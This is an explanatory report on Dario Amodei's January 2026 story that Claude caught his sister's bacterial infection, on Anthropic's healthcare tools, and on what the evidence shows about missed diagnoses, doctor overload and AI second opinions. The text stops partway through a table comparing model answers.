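# Dario Amodei's case for medical AI and Anthropic's human-in-charge guardrails, January 2026

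## What was the event, and what did Anthropic announce there?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience in San Francisco that the company's chatbot, Claude, had helped his sister when she had an infection during pregnancy. Her doctors thought it was viral, but Claude's answer was that it was probably bacterial. Amodei called this a second opinion and argued that it showed AI can catch what able but busy doctors overlook. His colleagues said that qualified people should check what Claude produces and stay responsible for medical decisions. Anthropic had launched a set of healthcare tools the day before, and that week it mainly wanted to reach executives who choose software for hospitals, insurers and drug companies.

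### The conference and the briefing

They were in town for the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference, which the bank holds in San Francisco each January. J.P. Morgan describes it as the industry's largest healthcare investment symposium. The conference is invitation-only and is meant to put companies, from large drug makers to young technology firms, in front of investors. The 2026 meeting ran from 12 to 15 January, according to BCG's *Highlights from JP Morgan 2026* (2026). Advisory Board's *The top 5 takeaways from J.P. Morgan's 2026 healthcare conference* (2026) reported that it was the 44th and drew over 500 companies and 8,000 people.

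Much of the talk was about money. Hospital finance chiefs spoke of stabilizing their accounts ahead of cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Drug company heads discussed the pricing deals they had signed with the Trump administration. Mehmet Oz, head of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the large public insurance programmes, met hundreds of hospital and insurance leaders. AI was also a big topic, and Anthropic was one of several companies with launches to announce.

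Amodei spoke at Anthropic's own event, not on the conference's stage. *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI* (Buntz, 2026), the fullest account of his remarks, has a headline that is easy to misread on this point. Its photo caption places Amodei and Mike Krieger, Anthropic's product chief, at "Anthropic's healthcare event during JPM Week". Buntz does not name the event, but it was almost certainly *The Briefing*, subtitled "Healthcare and Life Sciences", which Anthropic held and livestreamed on Monday 12 January, the day before the article appeared.

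A half-hour keynote began at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, followed by a half-hour panel of executives from Anthropic's customers. In-person attendees had an hour of networking beforehand and another half hour afterwards. Anthropic addressed the invitation to senior leaders who shape AI strategy at healthcare institutions, including risk officers and operations executives, and promised live demonstrations. The published agenda doesn't name the speakers, so this report relies on Buntz's account of who was there and what they said. Anthropic was presenting its product to customers and likely customers, and the programme had no speaker assigned to argue the other side.

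Former OpenAI executives and senior researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarize documents and write drafts. Individuals use Claude through an app, and companies can build it into their own software. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president. She is the patient in his story, so she was unusually well placed to know what Claude could do with a set of test results.

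Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, had been Anthropic's chief product officer for two years and was about to give up the post. Anthropic's *Introducing Labs*, published that same week, announced his move to a team that develops experimental products. eWEEK reported the news on 14 January in *Anthropic Makes Leadership Changes for Labs Expansion* (2026).

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, explained the healthcare tools to the press and took part in the demonstration at the event. He had joined Anthropic about six months earlier, after co-founding several computational biology startups. Amodei argued for using Claude, while Kauderer-Abrams was the bluntest about the limits on its role.

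### What Claude for Healthcare consists of

Anthropic published the announcement on Sunday 11 January, the day before the conference. It followed Claude for Life Sciences, a package for biotechnology and drug researchers released the previous October. In an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency at health systems* (2026), Kauderer-Abrams said, "These are not new models or even new products." He said Anthropic was announcing "a coherent set of connectors" that work with Claude however a customer accesses it. Some of the coverage nevertheless gave the impression that Anthropic had built a medical AI. Advisory Board called Claude for Healthcare "a new AI model", and the Fierce Healthcare article itself referred to models trained specifically for healthcare tasks.

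Anthropic credited the improved performance on medical tasks to advances in Claude's general intelligence and to Claude Opus 4.5, its latest all-purpose model at the time. Hospitals that signed up in January got the same kind of model as individual subscribers. Both could use the new links to medical data sources and the templates for common tasks. Hospitals could also get a legal arrangement for handling patient data.

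A connector is a link that lets Claude fetch information from an outside database or application, so that a user does not have to look it up and paste it in. Anthropic added connectors for three reference sources that American healthcare administrators use constantly:

- the CMS Coverage Database, which holds the national and local rules on what Medicare will pay for;
- ICD-10, the coding system for diagnoses and procedures that appears on medical bills;
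- the National Provider Identifier Registry, for checking that a clinician or clinic is who it claims to be.

Healthcare organizations could also use an existing connector to PubMed, an index of more than 35 million pieces of biomedical literature. None of these sources contains information about individual patients. Clinics and hospitals keep that information mainly in electronic health record (EHR) software. Elation Health, which makes EHR software, announced at the conference that it had built Claude into its product to write chart summaries and clinical insights.

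Anthropic put prior authorization first. This is an insurer's confirmation, required before some treatments, that the care is covered and necessary. Doctors dislike the delay and the paperwork. A 2024 American Medical Association survey, cited in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches AI healthcare tools amid OpenAI competition*, found that it took an average of 13 hours of physician and staff time a week. Anthropic supplied a sample "skill" for prior authorization, a template that an organization can adapt to its own policies. Claude retrieves the coverage requirements from CMS or the insurer's own policy, checks the clinical criteria against the patient's record, and proposes a decision, with supporting documents, for the insurer to review. Anthropic also offered Claude to clinics, to help them assemble an appeal when an insurer has refused to pay.

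A second sample skill drafts the protocol for a clinical trial, which sets out whom the trial will enrol, what it will measure and how. In a video Anthropic gave to reporters, Claude helped design a mid-stage trial of a hypothetical Parkinson's drug. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* that this cut the drafting from many days to about an hour. That figure comes from the company's own demonstration and covers only a first draft, not any time experts would need to correct it.

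Nearly all of this was office work. *Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* (Buntz, 2026), published on the day of the launch, described the company as building Claude into healthcare administration. Anthropic did suggest that, beyond office work, Claude could sort patients' messages to find the ones that need immediate attention, and that startups could use it to build tools that support clinical decisions. The package included no product for telling a viral infection from a bacterial one.

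### HIPAA, and whom it covers

The phrase "HIPAA-ready" appears throughout the announcement and most of the coverage. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is the US federal law on the privacy of health data held by certain organizations. *Who must follow HIPAA*, a US government guide, lists health plans, most providers (such as doctors, hospitals and pharmacies) and the clearinghouses that process health data. The law also covers "business associates", the outside firms that handle patient data for these organizations. A hospital that wants to run patient records through Claude therefore needs Anthropic to sign a business associate agreement, a contract accepting that role.

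That agreement was of limited use to a hospital until Anthropic extended it. Under earlier terms, Anthropic would sign one only for its programming interface, which software developers use to reach the model, and it told customers not to put patient data into the Claude chat products. The HIPAA-ready version opened the chat product to such data for organizations on the Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's support pages, the account's owner must first activate the HIPAA settings and accept the agreement, and a standard Enterprise plan without that step is not covered. In *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, Anthropic promises safeguards that support a customer's compliance, but the customer is still responsible for complying.

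Patients do not appear on the government's list, and Anthropic's HIPAA-ready offering is for organizations. Some press reports confused this offering with a separate set of links that Anthropic announced for consumers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Adds Features for Doctors, Patients in Health Push* (2026), for instance, described a single HIPAA-compliant offering for hospitals, medical providers and consumers. With the consumer links, subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans in the United States could connect Claude to their medical records through HealthEx, a startup that gathers a person's records from different providers, or to laboratory results through the testing company Function Health. Links to the health apps on Apple and Android phones were to follow within days. Anthropic said that users must opt in, that they can withdraw access at any time, and that it does not train models on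 their health data.

Daniela Amodei had used the consumer app and had to collect and upload her data by hand. The new links would spare a patient in her position much of that work. But Anthropic described their purpose modestly, saying that Claude would summarize a medical history, explain test results in plain language and prepare questions for an appointment.

### ChatGPT Health and the enterprise focus

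OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, launched its own health service on Wednesday 7 January and OpenAI for Healthcare, a suite for hospitals and clinicians, the next day. Anthropic's launch followed that Sunday. Kahn attributed the timing to competition between the leading AI companies for lucrative industries.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The new service gave them a separate space within ChatGPT where they could connect medical records and fitness apps. It began with a waitlist, and OpenAI didn't open it to adults across the United States until July. OpenAI said the service "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Amodei's story, told five days after OpenAI's announcement, was about a diagnosis and acting on it quickly. That went beyond both OpenAI's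 description of its product and the summaries and appointment questions in Anthropic's description of its own.

MedCity News' *Anthropic Follows OpenAI Into Healthcare* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI kept its consumer and professional services separate, while Anthropic put both on one platform. Kauderer-Abrams nevertheless told Fierce Healthcare that Anthropic's focus was firmly on enterprise customers rather than consumer health. That fits its business, since Anthropic had concentrated on selling to companies and had far fewer users than OpenAI, which had more than 800 million a week in January. Still, Kahn reported that Anthropic also wanted to serve consumers and had aimed the announcements at both groups. Its paying subscribers could connect their records immediately, while most of OpenAI's users were still waiting.

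Anthropic was still emphasizing paperwork later that year. On 16 November 2026 Syed Mohiuddin, its head of healthcare, told the HLTH USA conference in Las Vegas that the most immediate job for AI in medicine was to give clinicians time back, according to Deans (2026) in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*. How much time AI saves is uncertain. At the January launch Anthropic had cited customers with large savings, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which it said had cut the preparation of clinical documents from 12 weeks to 10 minutes. Deans cites a smaller reduction for a different task, writing notes. In a randomized trial with 238 outpatient physicians, one of two AI note-taking tools reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, and the other made no statistically significant difference. The trial did not measure whether patients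 got appointments any sooner.

Mohiuddin was more cautious about AI that acts on a patient's behalf. He said of chatbots that answer questions, "The gap from that to taking autonomous action has several steps." Developers would have to check whether a system has enough reliable information and how it behaves when users steer it towards the answer they want. He stressed that this was his own view, not a product plan, and he expected the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk.

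## What did Amodei say about his sister's infection, and what can one case show?

Daniela Amodei had an infection while she was pregnant, and her brother said she took it to "a bunch of fancy doctors", who all thought it was viral. She then uploaded her data to Claude, whose answer, as he recalled it, was "I think this is a bacterial infection." The answer also included a warning that the infection could turn systemic, or spread through the body, and that she might be "at serious risk" unless she took antibiotics within 48 hours. According to Buntz, testing then proved the model right.

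Dario Amodei said the doctors were clever enough to have worked this out but were busy. He called Claude's answer "a second opinion, and that is usually very helpful", and did not suggest that Claude should replace the doctors. He added that a model may go in directions a person is unlikely to take.

Claude could not examine Amodei's sister or order tests, as a clinician giving a second opinion normally can. It had only what she uploaded, and if that included blood counts or other laboratory results, her doctors had probably ordered the tests Claude relied on. She would also have needed a clinician to prescribe the antibiotics, since this kind requires a prescription in the United States. So even if every detail is accurate, Claude reopened a question that other people then had to settle.

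### The record behind the story

Buntz quotes Dario Amodei, but the warning about systemic infection and the sentence about testing, both important to the story, are in Buntz's own words. Both presumably come from the talk. Anthropic's event page has recordings of the sessions but no transcript.

Amodei had made a similar claim in mid-2025, when Stripe co-founder John Collison interviewed him for the podcast Cheeky Pint. They were discussing whether AI can make new discoveries, and Amodei argued that a discovery can be quite small. As an example, he said Claude had diagnosed a medical problem for "family members" after doctors missed it. He didn't mention a pregnancy or an infection. His sister may well have been one of the relatives, but he spoke in the plural, so he may have had several cases in mind.

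He also made a stronger claim to Collison than he did in January. He said Nobel Prize-winning biologists had told him they would see only the top 1% of doctors, because a language model gave them better advice than the other 99%. In January, he spoke to hospital and insurance executives about AI as a helpful second opinion.

The phrase "second opinion" was used in connection with Amodei before the launch. Eric Larsen, president of TowerBrook Advisors, interviewed him for *Incumbents and Insurgents*, a podcast featuring healthcare and technology executives. TowerBrook's *Champion others* dates the episode to 6 January 2026, six days before Anthropic's event. The episode's page, TowerBrook's *Dario Amodei*, lists "where AI is already acting as a clinical second opinion" among the topics. The page mentions no patient or illness, so it cannot be compared with Amodei's story about his sister.

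Daniela Amodei is best placed to confirm what happened, but she talked about Claude and health in at least two long interviews in 2026 without telling the story. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, recorded in January, she said Anthropic had always wanted a human in the loop (a person who checks the output before anyone relies on it) for much of AI's work. Health was her first example of a decision important enough to need one.

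She said more in a conversation at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published on 29 June with a lightly edited machine transcript. When a student asked how people should protect their health data, she said that medical questions are probably among the most common casual uses of Claude and that she asks them all the time, about herself and her children. She said that in her own experience "Claude has been right more often than my doctors about complex medical ...", but added in the same sentence, "I would never do something without checking with a licensed medical professional."

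Her remark about accuracy is a bigger claim than her brother's, because he described one infection and she compared success rates over several cases. She didn't give a count or explain how she knew who had been right. Her advice was more careful. She told the students not to take the models on faith, because they sometimes make things up and cannot examine anyone. She suggested thinking of Claude as a friend who is a very good doctor, though perhaps not a specialist, and who can help a patient prepare to talk to a specialist. Earlier in the conversation, she had admitted that she sometimes blindly trusts an AI tool's answer, although she wasn't talking about medicine then.

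The two halves of her sentence are compatible, because even an adviser who is right more often than the doctor will sometimes be wrong, and a doctor who makes different mistakes can catch some of those errors. Her rule also fits her brother's story, in which somebody ran a test before anyone concluded that Claude was right.

The Stanford conversation also helps date the illness. She said that her children were almost five and almost one, so the younger must have been born around the middle of 2025. Dario Amodei told Cheeky Pint that Anthropic had no product at the start of 2023, so she could not have used the Claude app while pregnant with the older child. If the infection came during her pregnancy with the younger child, it fell between autumn 2024 and summer 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the model it was promoting at the event, in November 2025, so an older model would have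 given the answer. Her case is therefore only indirect evidence about Opus 4.5, though the newer model may well have done at least as well.

### Missing details

The published accounts leave out most of what a doctor would ask about. They do not identify the organism, the part of the body it infected or the tests that confirmed it. They also omit the data she uploaded, the wording of her question, the version of Claude, the doctors' reasoning and the treatment. Buntz reports that Claude brought up antibiotics, but not whether she took them. A patient has no duty to publish her records, but her company's chief executive used the case at a product launch, so it is fair to ask how much it can show.

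Some of these details could change the meaning of the story. Infections develop over days, so a doctor who sees a patient on the first day of a fever may reasonably judge it viral, while a colleague or chatbot assessing the same illness on the fourth day has more to go on. Patients can also pick up a bacterial infection on top of a viral one, as sometimes happens with pneumonia after influenza, in which case the doctors and Claude could both have been right.

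"Testing" could mean a urine culture or a blood culture, and the difference matters because healthy people carry bacteria. In 2–10% of pregnancies, the woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, according to teaching slides from OHSU (2026), a medical university in Oregon. A pregnant woman with an ordinary virus could therefore have a positive urine culture by coincidence. A blood culture that grew a dangerous organism would be much stronger confirmation, since blood is normally sterile.

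### Telling a viral infection from a bacterial one

Doctors need to tell bacterial from viral infections because antibiotics work only against bacteria. Both can cause fever, aches and exhaustion, so doctors have to combine several clues, starting with where the symptoms are. A cough and a runny nose in a household full of colds point towards a virus, while burning on urination or pain in one flank points towards bacteria in the urinary tract.

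Blood tests shift the odds further, because bacterial infections tend to raise the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and the levels of two proteins, C-reactive protein and procalcitonin. The ranges for bacterial and viral infections overlap too much for any of these measurements to settle the diagnosis alone. A swab test can detect several common viruses within minutes or hours. To identify a bacterium, a laboratory often has to grow it from urine, blood or another sample, which usually takes a day or more. Doctors frequently have to choose a treatment before the result arrives.

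Pregnancy makes it harder to recognize sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In healthy pregnant women, the heart beats faster, breathing deepens, blood pressure dips for part of the pregnancy and the white cell count rises. Doctors look for similar changes when they suspect sepsis, so they can mistake a raised pulse or white count for a normal effect of pregnancy. Young, healthy women may also look fairly well until they deteriorate quickly.

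Bacterial infections are common in pregnancy. OHSU lists urinary tract infections first, at about 8% of pregnancies, with *E. coli* the main cause. Kidney infection, the most serious form, occurs in 1–2%. The growing uterus raises the risk by pressing on the ureters, the tubes that drain the kidneys. Listeriosis, a much rarer illness caught from contaminated food, often feels like mild flu in pregnancy, so even a careful doctor can misdiagnose it. It can cause miscarriage or stillbirth, and doctors usually diagnose it by growing the bacteria from blood. Nothing links Daniela Amodei's illness to either infection, but the mistake her brother described is medically plausible.

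An untreated bacterial infection during pregnancy can reach the bloodstream, bring on early labour or infect the baby. When a patient is in shock or probably has sepsis, international guidelines call for antibiotics within an hour. When sepsis is only a possibility, doctors have up to about three hours to investigate before they treat. The 48-hour window in Dario Amodei's story could make sense for an infection that had not yet spread, but it would be dangerous advice for a woman who already had sepsis. Without knowing his sister's symptoms, we can't tell how well it fitted her case. The later testing couldn't settle that either, because a culture can confirm that bacteria were present but not what would have happened on the third day without treatment.

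Needless antibiotics usually do less harm to the individual, but they can cause rashes, diarrhoea and occasionally a severe allergic reaction. Sometimes they lead to a bowel infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which multiplies when antibiotics kill competing bacteria. Wide use also breeds resistant bacteria. Penicillins have a long record of safe use in pregnancy, but doctors generally avoid some other classes during pregnancy, such as tetracyclines, which can discolour the child's teeth. A patient who wrongly believes she has a bacterial infection may also stop looking for the real cause of her symptoms.

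### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 patients with viral infections, but 100 of them actually have bacterial ones. All 1,000 put their data into an AI system. The system flags 80% of the bacterial cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the viral cases unflagged (its specificity).

| | Bacterial | Viral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags a bacterial infection | 80 | 90 | 170 |
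| AI agrees that it is viral | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The AI classifies 890 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but only 80 of the 170 patients it flags (47%) have a bacterial infection. Viral patients outnumber bacterial ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of the viral patients produces 90 flags, more than the 80 from correctly flagging 80% of the bacterial patients.

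A patient with a flag can't easily tell whether she is one of the 80 or one of the 90. Dario Amodei made a related point to Cheeky Pint. He said callers have reason to distrust a customer service agent who slurs his words, but a language model sounds just as coherent when it is wrong.

The flag is still useful, because it raises a patient's chance of having a bacterial infection from 10% to 47%. Flags are eight times as common among bacterial cases as among viral ones (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a bacterial infection by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9. Without a flag, the chance drops to 20 in 830, or 2.4%.

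Whether 47% is enough depends on what she wants to do with it. A urine or blood culture is cheap and carries very little risk, so it is worth ordering at 47% and often at much lower probabilities. Suppose all 170 flagged patients have a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (also invented figures), and that its errors are unrelated to the AI's. It would be positive for 72 of the 80 bacterial patients and 9 of the 90 viral ones, so 72 of the 81 positive results, or 89%, would be correct.

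Doctors who treated every flagged patient at once would prescribe 90 needless courses of antibiotics. If they waited for the test, they would prescribe only nine needless courses, but they would leave eight bacterial infections untreated and treat the other 72 late.

That delay matters more for some patients than for others. If doctors can't wait for a test, treatment makes sense when the probability of a bacterial infection is higher than H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating someone who has a virus and B is the benefit of treating someone who has a bacterial infection. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and a flagged patient's probability is just below it. If the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 25%, and a flagged patient's probability is well above it. For a pregnant woman with signs of sepsis, the benefit is so large that the threshold is only a few per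 cent. Her doctors would take cultures, start antibiotics immediately and reconsider when the results came back.

At best, then, the AI's flag gives the probability. The doctor and patient still have to judge the benefit and harm, which depend on how ill she is, what she is allergic to and how soon a result will come.

The 47% also depends on how many bacterial infections the doctors missed. If they had missed only 20 among the 1,000, the same AI would flag 16 bacterial patients and 98 viral ones, and a flag would be right 14% of the time. In the Amodei story, several doctors had agreed on a virus, which should make a contrary answer from Claude less likely to be correct. But the effect may be smaller than it looks, because doctors who see the same patient often work from the same results and read each other's notes, so they can share a mistake.

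### Why successes get retold

Of the 1,000 invented patients, 80 could truthfully tell a story like Daniela Amodei's. A worthless AI that answered "bacterial" at random half the time would flag 50 of the 100 bacterial infections, and those 50 patients could truthfully tell the same story. It would also give a false alarm to 450 people with viruses. Nobody could tell the useful system from the worthless one by hearing one of these stories. They would need to count the false alarms and the misses.

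Few people hear about those cases. After a false alarm, a patient tests negative and goes home relieved, with little to tell. False reassurance is even harder to spot. When the doctor and the chatbot both say that an infection is viral, the doctor has less reason to order a culture, so the 20 missed infections stay hidden among 830 people. Some of those 20 patients recover on their own, while others get worse and go to hospital, where staff may never learn that the patient had asked a chatbot.

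Successes make much better stories. In Upworthy's *Pregnant woman revealed a minor health concern to ChatGPT* (2025), a woman mentioned an unusual feeling to the chatbot for fun, and it told her to call an ambulance. The article credits that reply with saving her and her baby. In Axios' *After a near-death experience, ChatGPT gave me closure my doctors didn't* (2026), a journalist describes nearly bleeding to death three times in the months after her first child was born. She uploaded all 820 pages of her medical record and felt that ChatGPT explained what had happened better than a dozen human providers. Because she asked about past events, the answer is harder to check than a diagnosis that a laboratory can test.

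Both accounts may be entirely accurate, but they are also the kind of story editors want, since few people would read an article about a chatbot that agreed with the doctor. OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If it rescued only one in a million of them, there would still be 230 successes to report every week.

Dario Amodei has argued that publicity tends to work against AI. In *The Co-Founders of Claude AI Tell Oprah About the Impact Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of The Oprah Podcast, he said that harms, such as suicides in which a chatbot played a part, happen quickly, while benefits such as new cancer drugs take years to arrive. He has a point about the worst harms, which end up in court and in the newspapers. But reports of deaths don't make up for missing reports of ordinary errors. Neither those reports nor the rescue stories show how many people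 paid for an unnecessary test or stayed at home a day too long.

Amodei's own story was subject to further selection, because he chose it for a product launch and the patient was the company's president. If Claude had given his relatives a dozen unhelpful answers, he would have had no reason to mention them to customers. This selection is no reason to think the story is false.

Buntz called the anecdote "a sample of one". One correct answer in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true success rate. Even that range is valid only if the case was chosen at random.

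If the story is accurate, even a single case shows that a general-purpose chatbot can suggest a correct diagnosis that several doctors missed, using only data the patient put together herself. With better documentation, the case might also show how they missed it. They may have overlooked a result, or Claude's answer may have drawn on a symptom that none of them had asked about. Other doctors could then check whether they make the same mistake, which is one reason medical journals publish case reports. To estimate how often Claude would help and how often it would mislead, researchers would need to choose a set of cases before seeing the answers.

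## Do doctors miss diagnoses because they are overloaded, and is a model more consistent?

Dario Amodei said his sister's doctors missed the infection because they were busy. According to Buntz, he told the audience that the model "seems superior in its ability to be consistent", is patient and does not get overloaded.

The argument is that doctors can usually reach the right diagnosis from the information they have, but miss it when they have too many patients to think about. A model gives the thousandth patient the same attention as the first, the argument goes, so it will catch some of what doctors miss. This conclusion doesn't depend entirely on overload, since a second reader can catch a mistake whatever caused it. But the cause affects how many mistakes a second reader can catch. They can find an abnormal blood result that the doctor overlooked, but not the result of a test the doctor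 never ordered.

### How common and how harmful missed diagnoses are

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 795,000 Americans a year die or suffer permanent disability after doctors miss or delay the diagnosis of a dangerous disease. The estimate includes 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities.

The United States has no register of diagnostic errors, so the team calculated the figure from other data. They counted 13.7 million new cases a year of serious vascular events (such as strokes), infections and cancers. Earlier clinical studies suggested that doctors initially miss 11.1% of these cases and that 4.4% of all these patients, or about 603,000 people, are seriously harmed as a result. Other studies attributed 75.8% of all serious harm from diagnostic error to these three disease groups, so the team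 divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get the total.

Amodei's example involves an infection, the category that accounted for the largest share of harm from missed diagnoses, at 34%. Sepsis and pneumonia were among the five diseases that caused the most harm.

The total is much less certain than it looks. Newman-Toker and his co-authors give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and counting hospital diagnoses more strictly lowers the estimate to 549,000. They could not say how many of these deaths and disabilities a prompt diagnosis would have prevented. They also note that fewer than one in 1,000 visits to a doctor leads to serious harm of this kind.

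Some of the error rates came from a 2022 federal report on emergency departments, also by Newman-Toker and colleagues, which put diagnostic errors at 5.7% of visits, according to *Framing diagnostic error*. *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report* describes how ten emergency medicine organizations objected to the report and questioned its references, interpretation of the data and accuracy.

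Reviewing individual patients' records gives a more direct count, though on a smaller scale. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a Swiss study published in February 2026, found errors in the care of 52 of 347 patients (15%). Infections were again the diagnoses most often missed or delayed. The errors harmed 43 of the 52 patients, five of them seriously. Hospital inpatients are generally sicker than people who visit a clinic, so their error rate should be higher. *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* reports an estimate of about 5% for American outpatients, or 12 million adults a year.

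### Workload and burnout

*Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (Porter, Boyd and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a primary care doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to follow all the national guidelines. Buntz cited this figure in support of Amodei's point. The researchers used a national health survey to create hypothetical lists of 2,500 adult patients, worked out what the guidelines recommend for each person, and added up the minutes, without timing any doctors.

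Preventive care took 14.1 of the 26.7 hours, and most of that was counselling, including 4.1 hours a day on obesity. Care for long-term diseases took 7.2 hours and paperwork took 3.2. Acute care, which would include a patient with a fever, took only 2.2 hours. The total fell to 9.3 hours when nurses, dieticians and counsellors took over the work they are qualified to do.

This is good evidence that the guidelines recommend more care than one doctor can deliver, but weak evidence that doctors have no time to diagnose infections, because a doctor who is short of time can skip the diet advice first. Buntz also cited a more relevant survey, in which 67% of clinicians said they needed more time with new patients than their schedule allowed, and 53% said the same of follow-up visits.

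Burnout is emotional exhaustion and detachment from patients that doctors develop under prolonged stress at work. *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) reports that 41.9% of American physicians had at least one symptom in 2025, down from 48.2% in 2023. The American Medical Association (AMA) collected these figures from organizations that took part in its survey programme, so they may not represent the whole profession. A longer series, in the AMA's *National physician burnout survey*, shows 45.5% in 2011, 62.8% in 2021 and 45.2% in 2023. However, a doctors' lobby group found burnout rising as more doctors go to work for corporations, according to *Doctors say they feel pressured to prioritize corporate interests over patients* (Hughes, 2026).

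The usual evidence that strain leads to mistakes is a 2014 survey of 6,695 physicians, analysed in *Physician Burnout, Well-being, and Work Unit Safety Grades* (Tawfik, Profit and colleagues, 2018). About one in ten respondents worried that they had made a major medical error in the previous three months. Of those, 77.6% had symptoms of burnout, compared with 51.5% of the rest. After adjusting for other differences between the doctors, those with burnout had 2.2 times the odds of reporting an error. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a later pooled analysis of 13 studies, in which the odds were 2.7 times as high.

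A survey taken at one moment can't show whether burnout or errors came first. Making a serious mistake is distressing, and two studies that followed trainee doctors over time found that errors predicted later burnout and burnout predicted later errors. Exhausted doctors may also judge their own work more harshly. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, an overview of earlier reviews, includes two in which burnout was associated with more self-reported errors but not with more errors in chart audits. Tawfik and colleagues reply that earlier research found a good match between self-reported and recorded errors.

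Only 20% of the errors in the 2014 survey were wrong diagnoses. Weekly working hours did not independently predict errors, which seems to weaken Amodei's case, but the statistical model also adjusted for burnout and fatigue. If long hours cause mistakes by wearing doctors out, adjusting for fatigue would hide much of the effect.

### Experiments on time pressure

Researchers can test whether time pressure causes diagnostic errors by giving doctors the same cases and hurrying only some of them. One team did this with 42 physicians, making one group feel that they were falling behind. The hurried doctors answered faster and were less accurate. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* reports that two other experiments did not find the same drop in accuracy.

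In a 2025 experiment, *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, time pressure made emergency physicians quicker but had no statistically significant effect on whether they thought of a blood clot in the lung, though the study was small enough to have missed a real effect. The way the researchers framed the case did make a difference. Interruptions had no measurable effect in any of the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*.

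Time pressure lowered scores more when people searched for answers. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions, then tried again with a search system for medical literature. With plenty of time, they raised their score from 36% to 65%. Under high time pressure, their score rose only from 31% to 41%. A busy doctor may therefore get less out of a reference tool than a patient with more time, and the same could be true of a chatbot.

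Experiments like these last minutes or hours and can't reproduce the end of a long shift. Hospital records cover whole shifts, but those in *Emergency Department Boarding, Crowding, and Error* don't show the expected pattern either. Over five years in one emergency department, error rates did not rise with crowding and fell slightly as patient numbers went up. Errors were more common among the sickest patients and among those waiting in the department for a hospital bed.

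Overload probably causes some missed diagnoses, but the evidence is mixed, and nobody has shown what share it causes. In Daniela Amodei's case, the only evidence that her doctors were too busy is her brother's remark.

### What a second reader could fix

Doctors also miss diagnoses when they are not in a hurry. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the diagnostic errors in a study by Graber and colleagues, cited in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*. One example is premature closure, in which a doctor accepts a plausible diagnosis and stops considering others.

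A second reader is well placed to catch this kind of mistake, because the evidence is already in the record and the reader has no earlier opinion to defend. Claude can be that second reader for a patient who uploads her results. It may do less well if she first tells it that three doctors think the infection is viral, because their conclusion then becomes part of its input.

Missing information is harder to fix. In one of the Swiss cases, a patient's thinking deteriorated over two weeks after a fall. A brain scan soon after the fall had pointed to possible vascular dementia, and the emergency team decided not to repeat it. Another reader of the same file would have had only the old scan and could at most have suggested a new one.

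Other diagnoses are missed after the doctor has assessed the patient, as when a laboratory reports a result after the patient has gone home and nobody reads it. Software with continuous access to the hospital's records could flag that result, but a chatbot can't unless the patient obtains it and asks. When a disease looks nothing like its textbook description, the data may contain too little evidence for any doctor or model to identify it.

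These causes overlap, since a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early often fails to order the test that would have prompted a second look. The 74% is therefore not the share that a second reader could prevent.

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that halving diagnostic errors in the five most harmful diseases could prevent about 150,000 deaths and disabilities a year. They say a system improves diagnosis only if it misses fewer cases without falsely flagging more healthy people.

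### Asking a model the same question again

"Consistent" could mean that a model doesn't get worse as the day goes on, which is a fair claim because a new session carries over no fatigue from earlier patients. It could also mean giving the same answer when asked the same question twice, which models often fail to do.

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, tested six models on four short vignettes (written patient cases). They put each case to each model five times, in a fresh session every time. The questions were:

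- whether to transfuse a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin was just below the usual threshold;
- whether to restart a blood thinner two days after treatment for a bleeding ulcer;
- whether to discharge a man recovering from pneumonia after a slightly worse kidney test;
- whether to give a woman at high risk of stroke a temporary substitute ("bridging") while she stopped her blood thinner for a procedure.

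The table gives each model's majority answer and the number of runs, out of five, that produced it.

| Model | Transfuse? | Restart? | Discharge? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No (3) | No (5) | No (4) | No (5) |
| GPT-4o | No (4) | Yes (4) | Yes (5) | No (5) |
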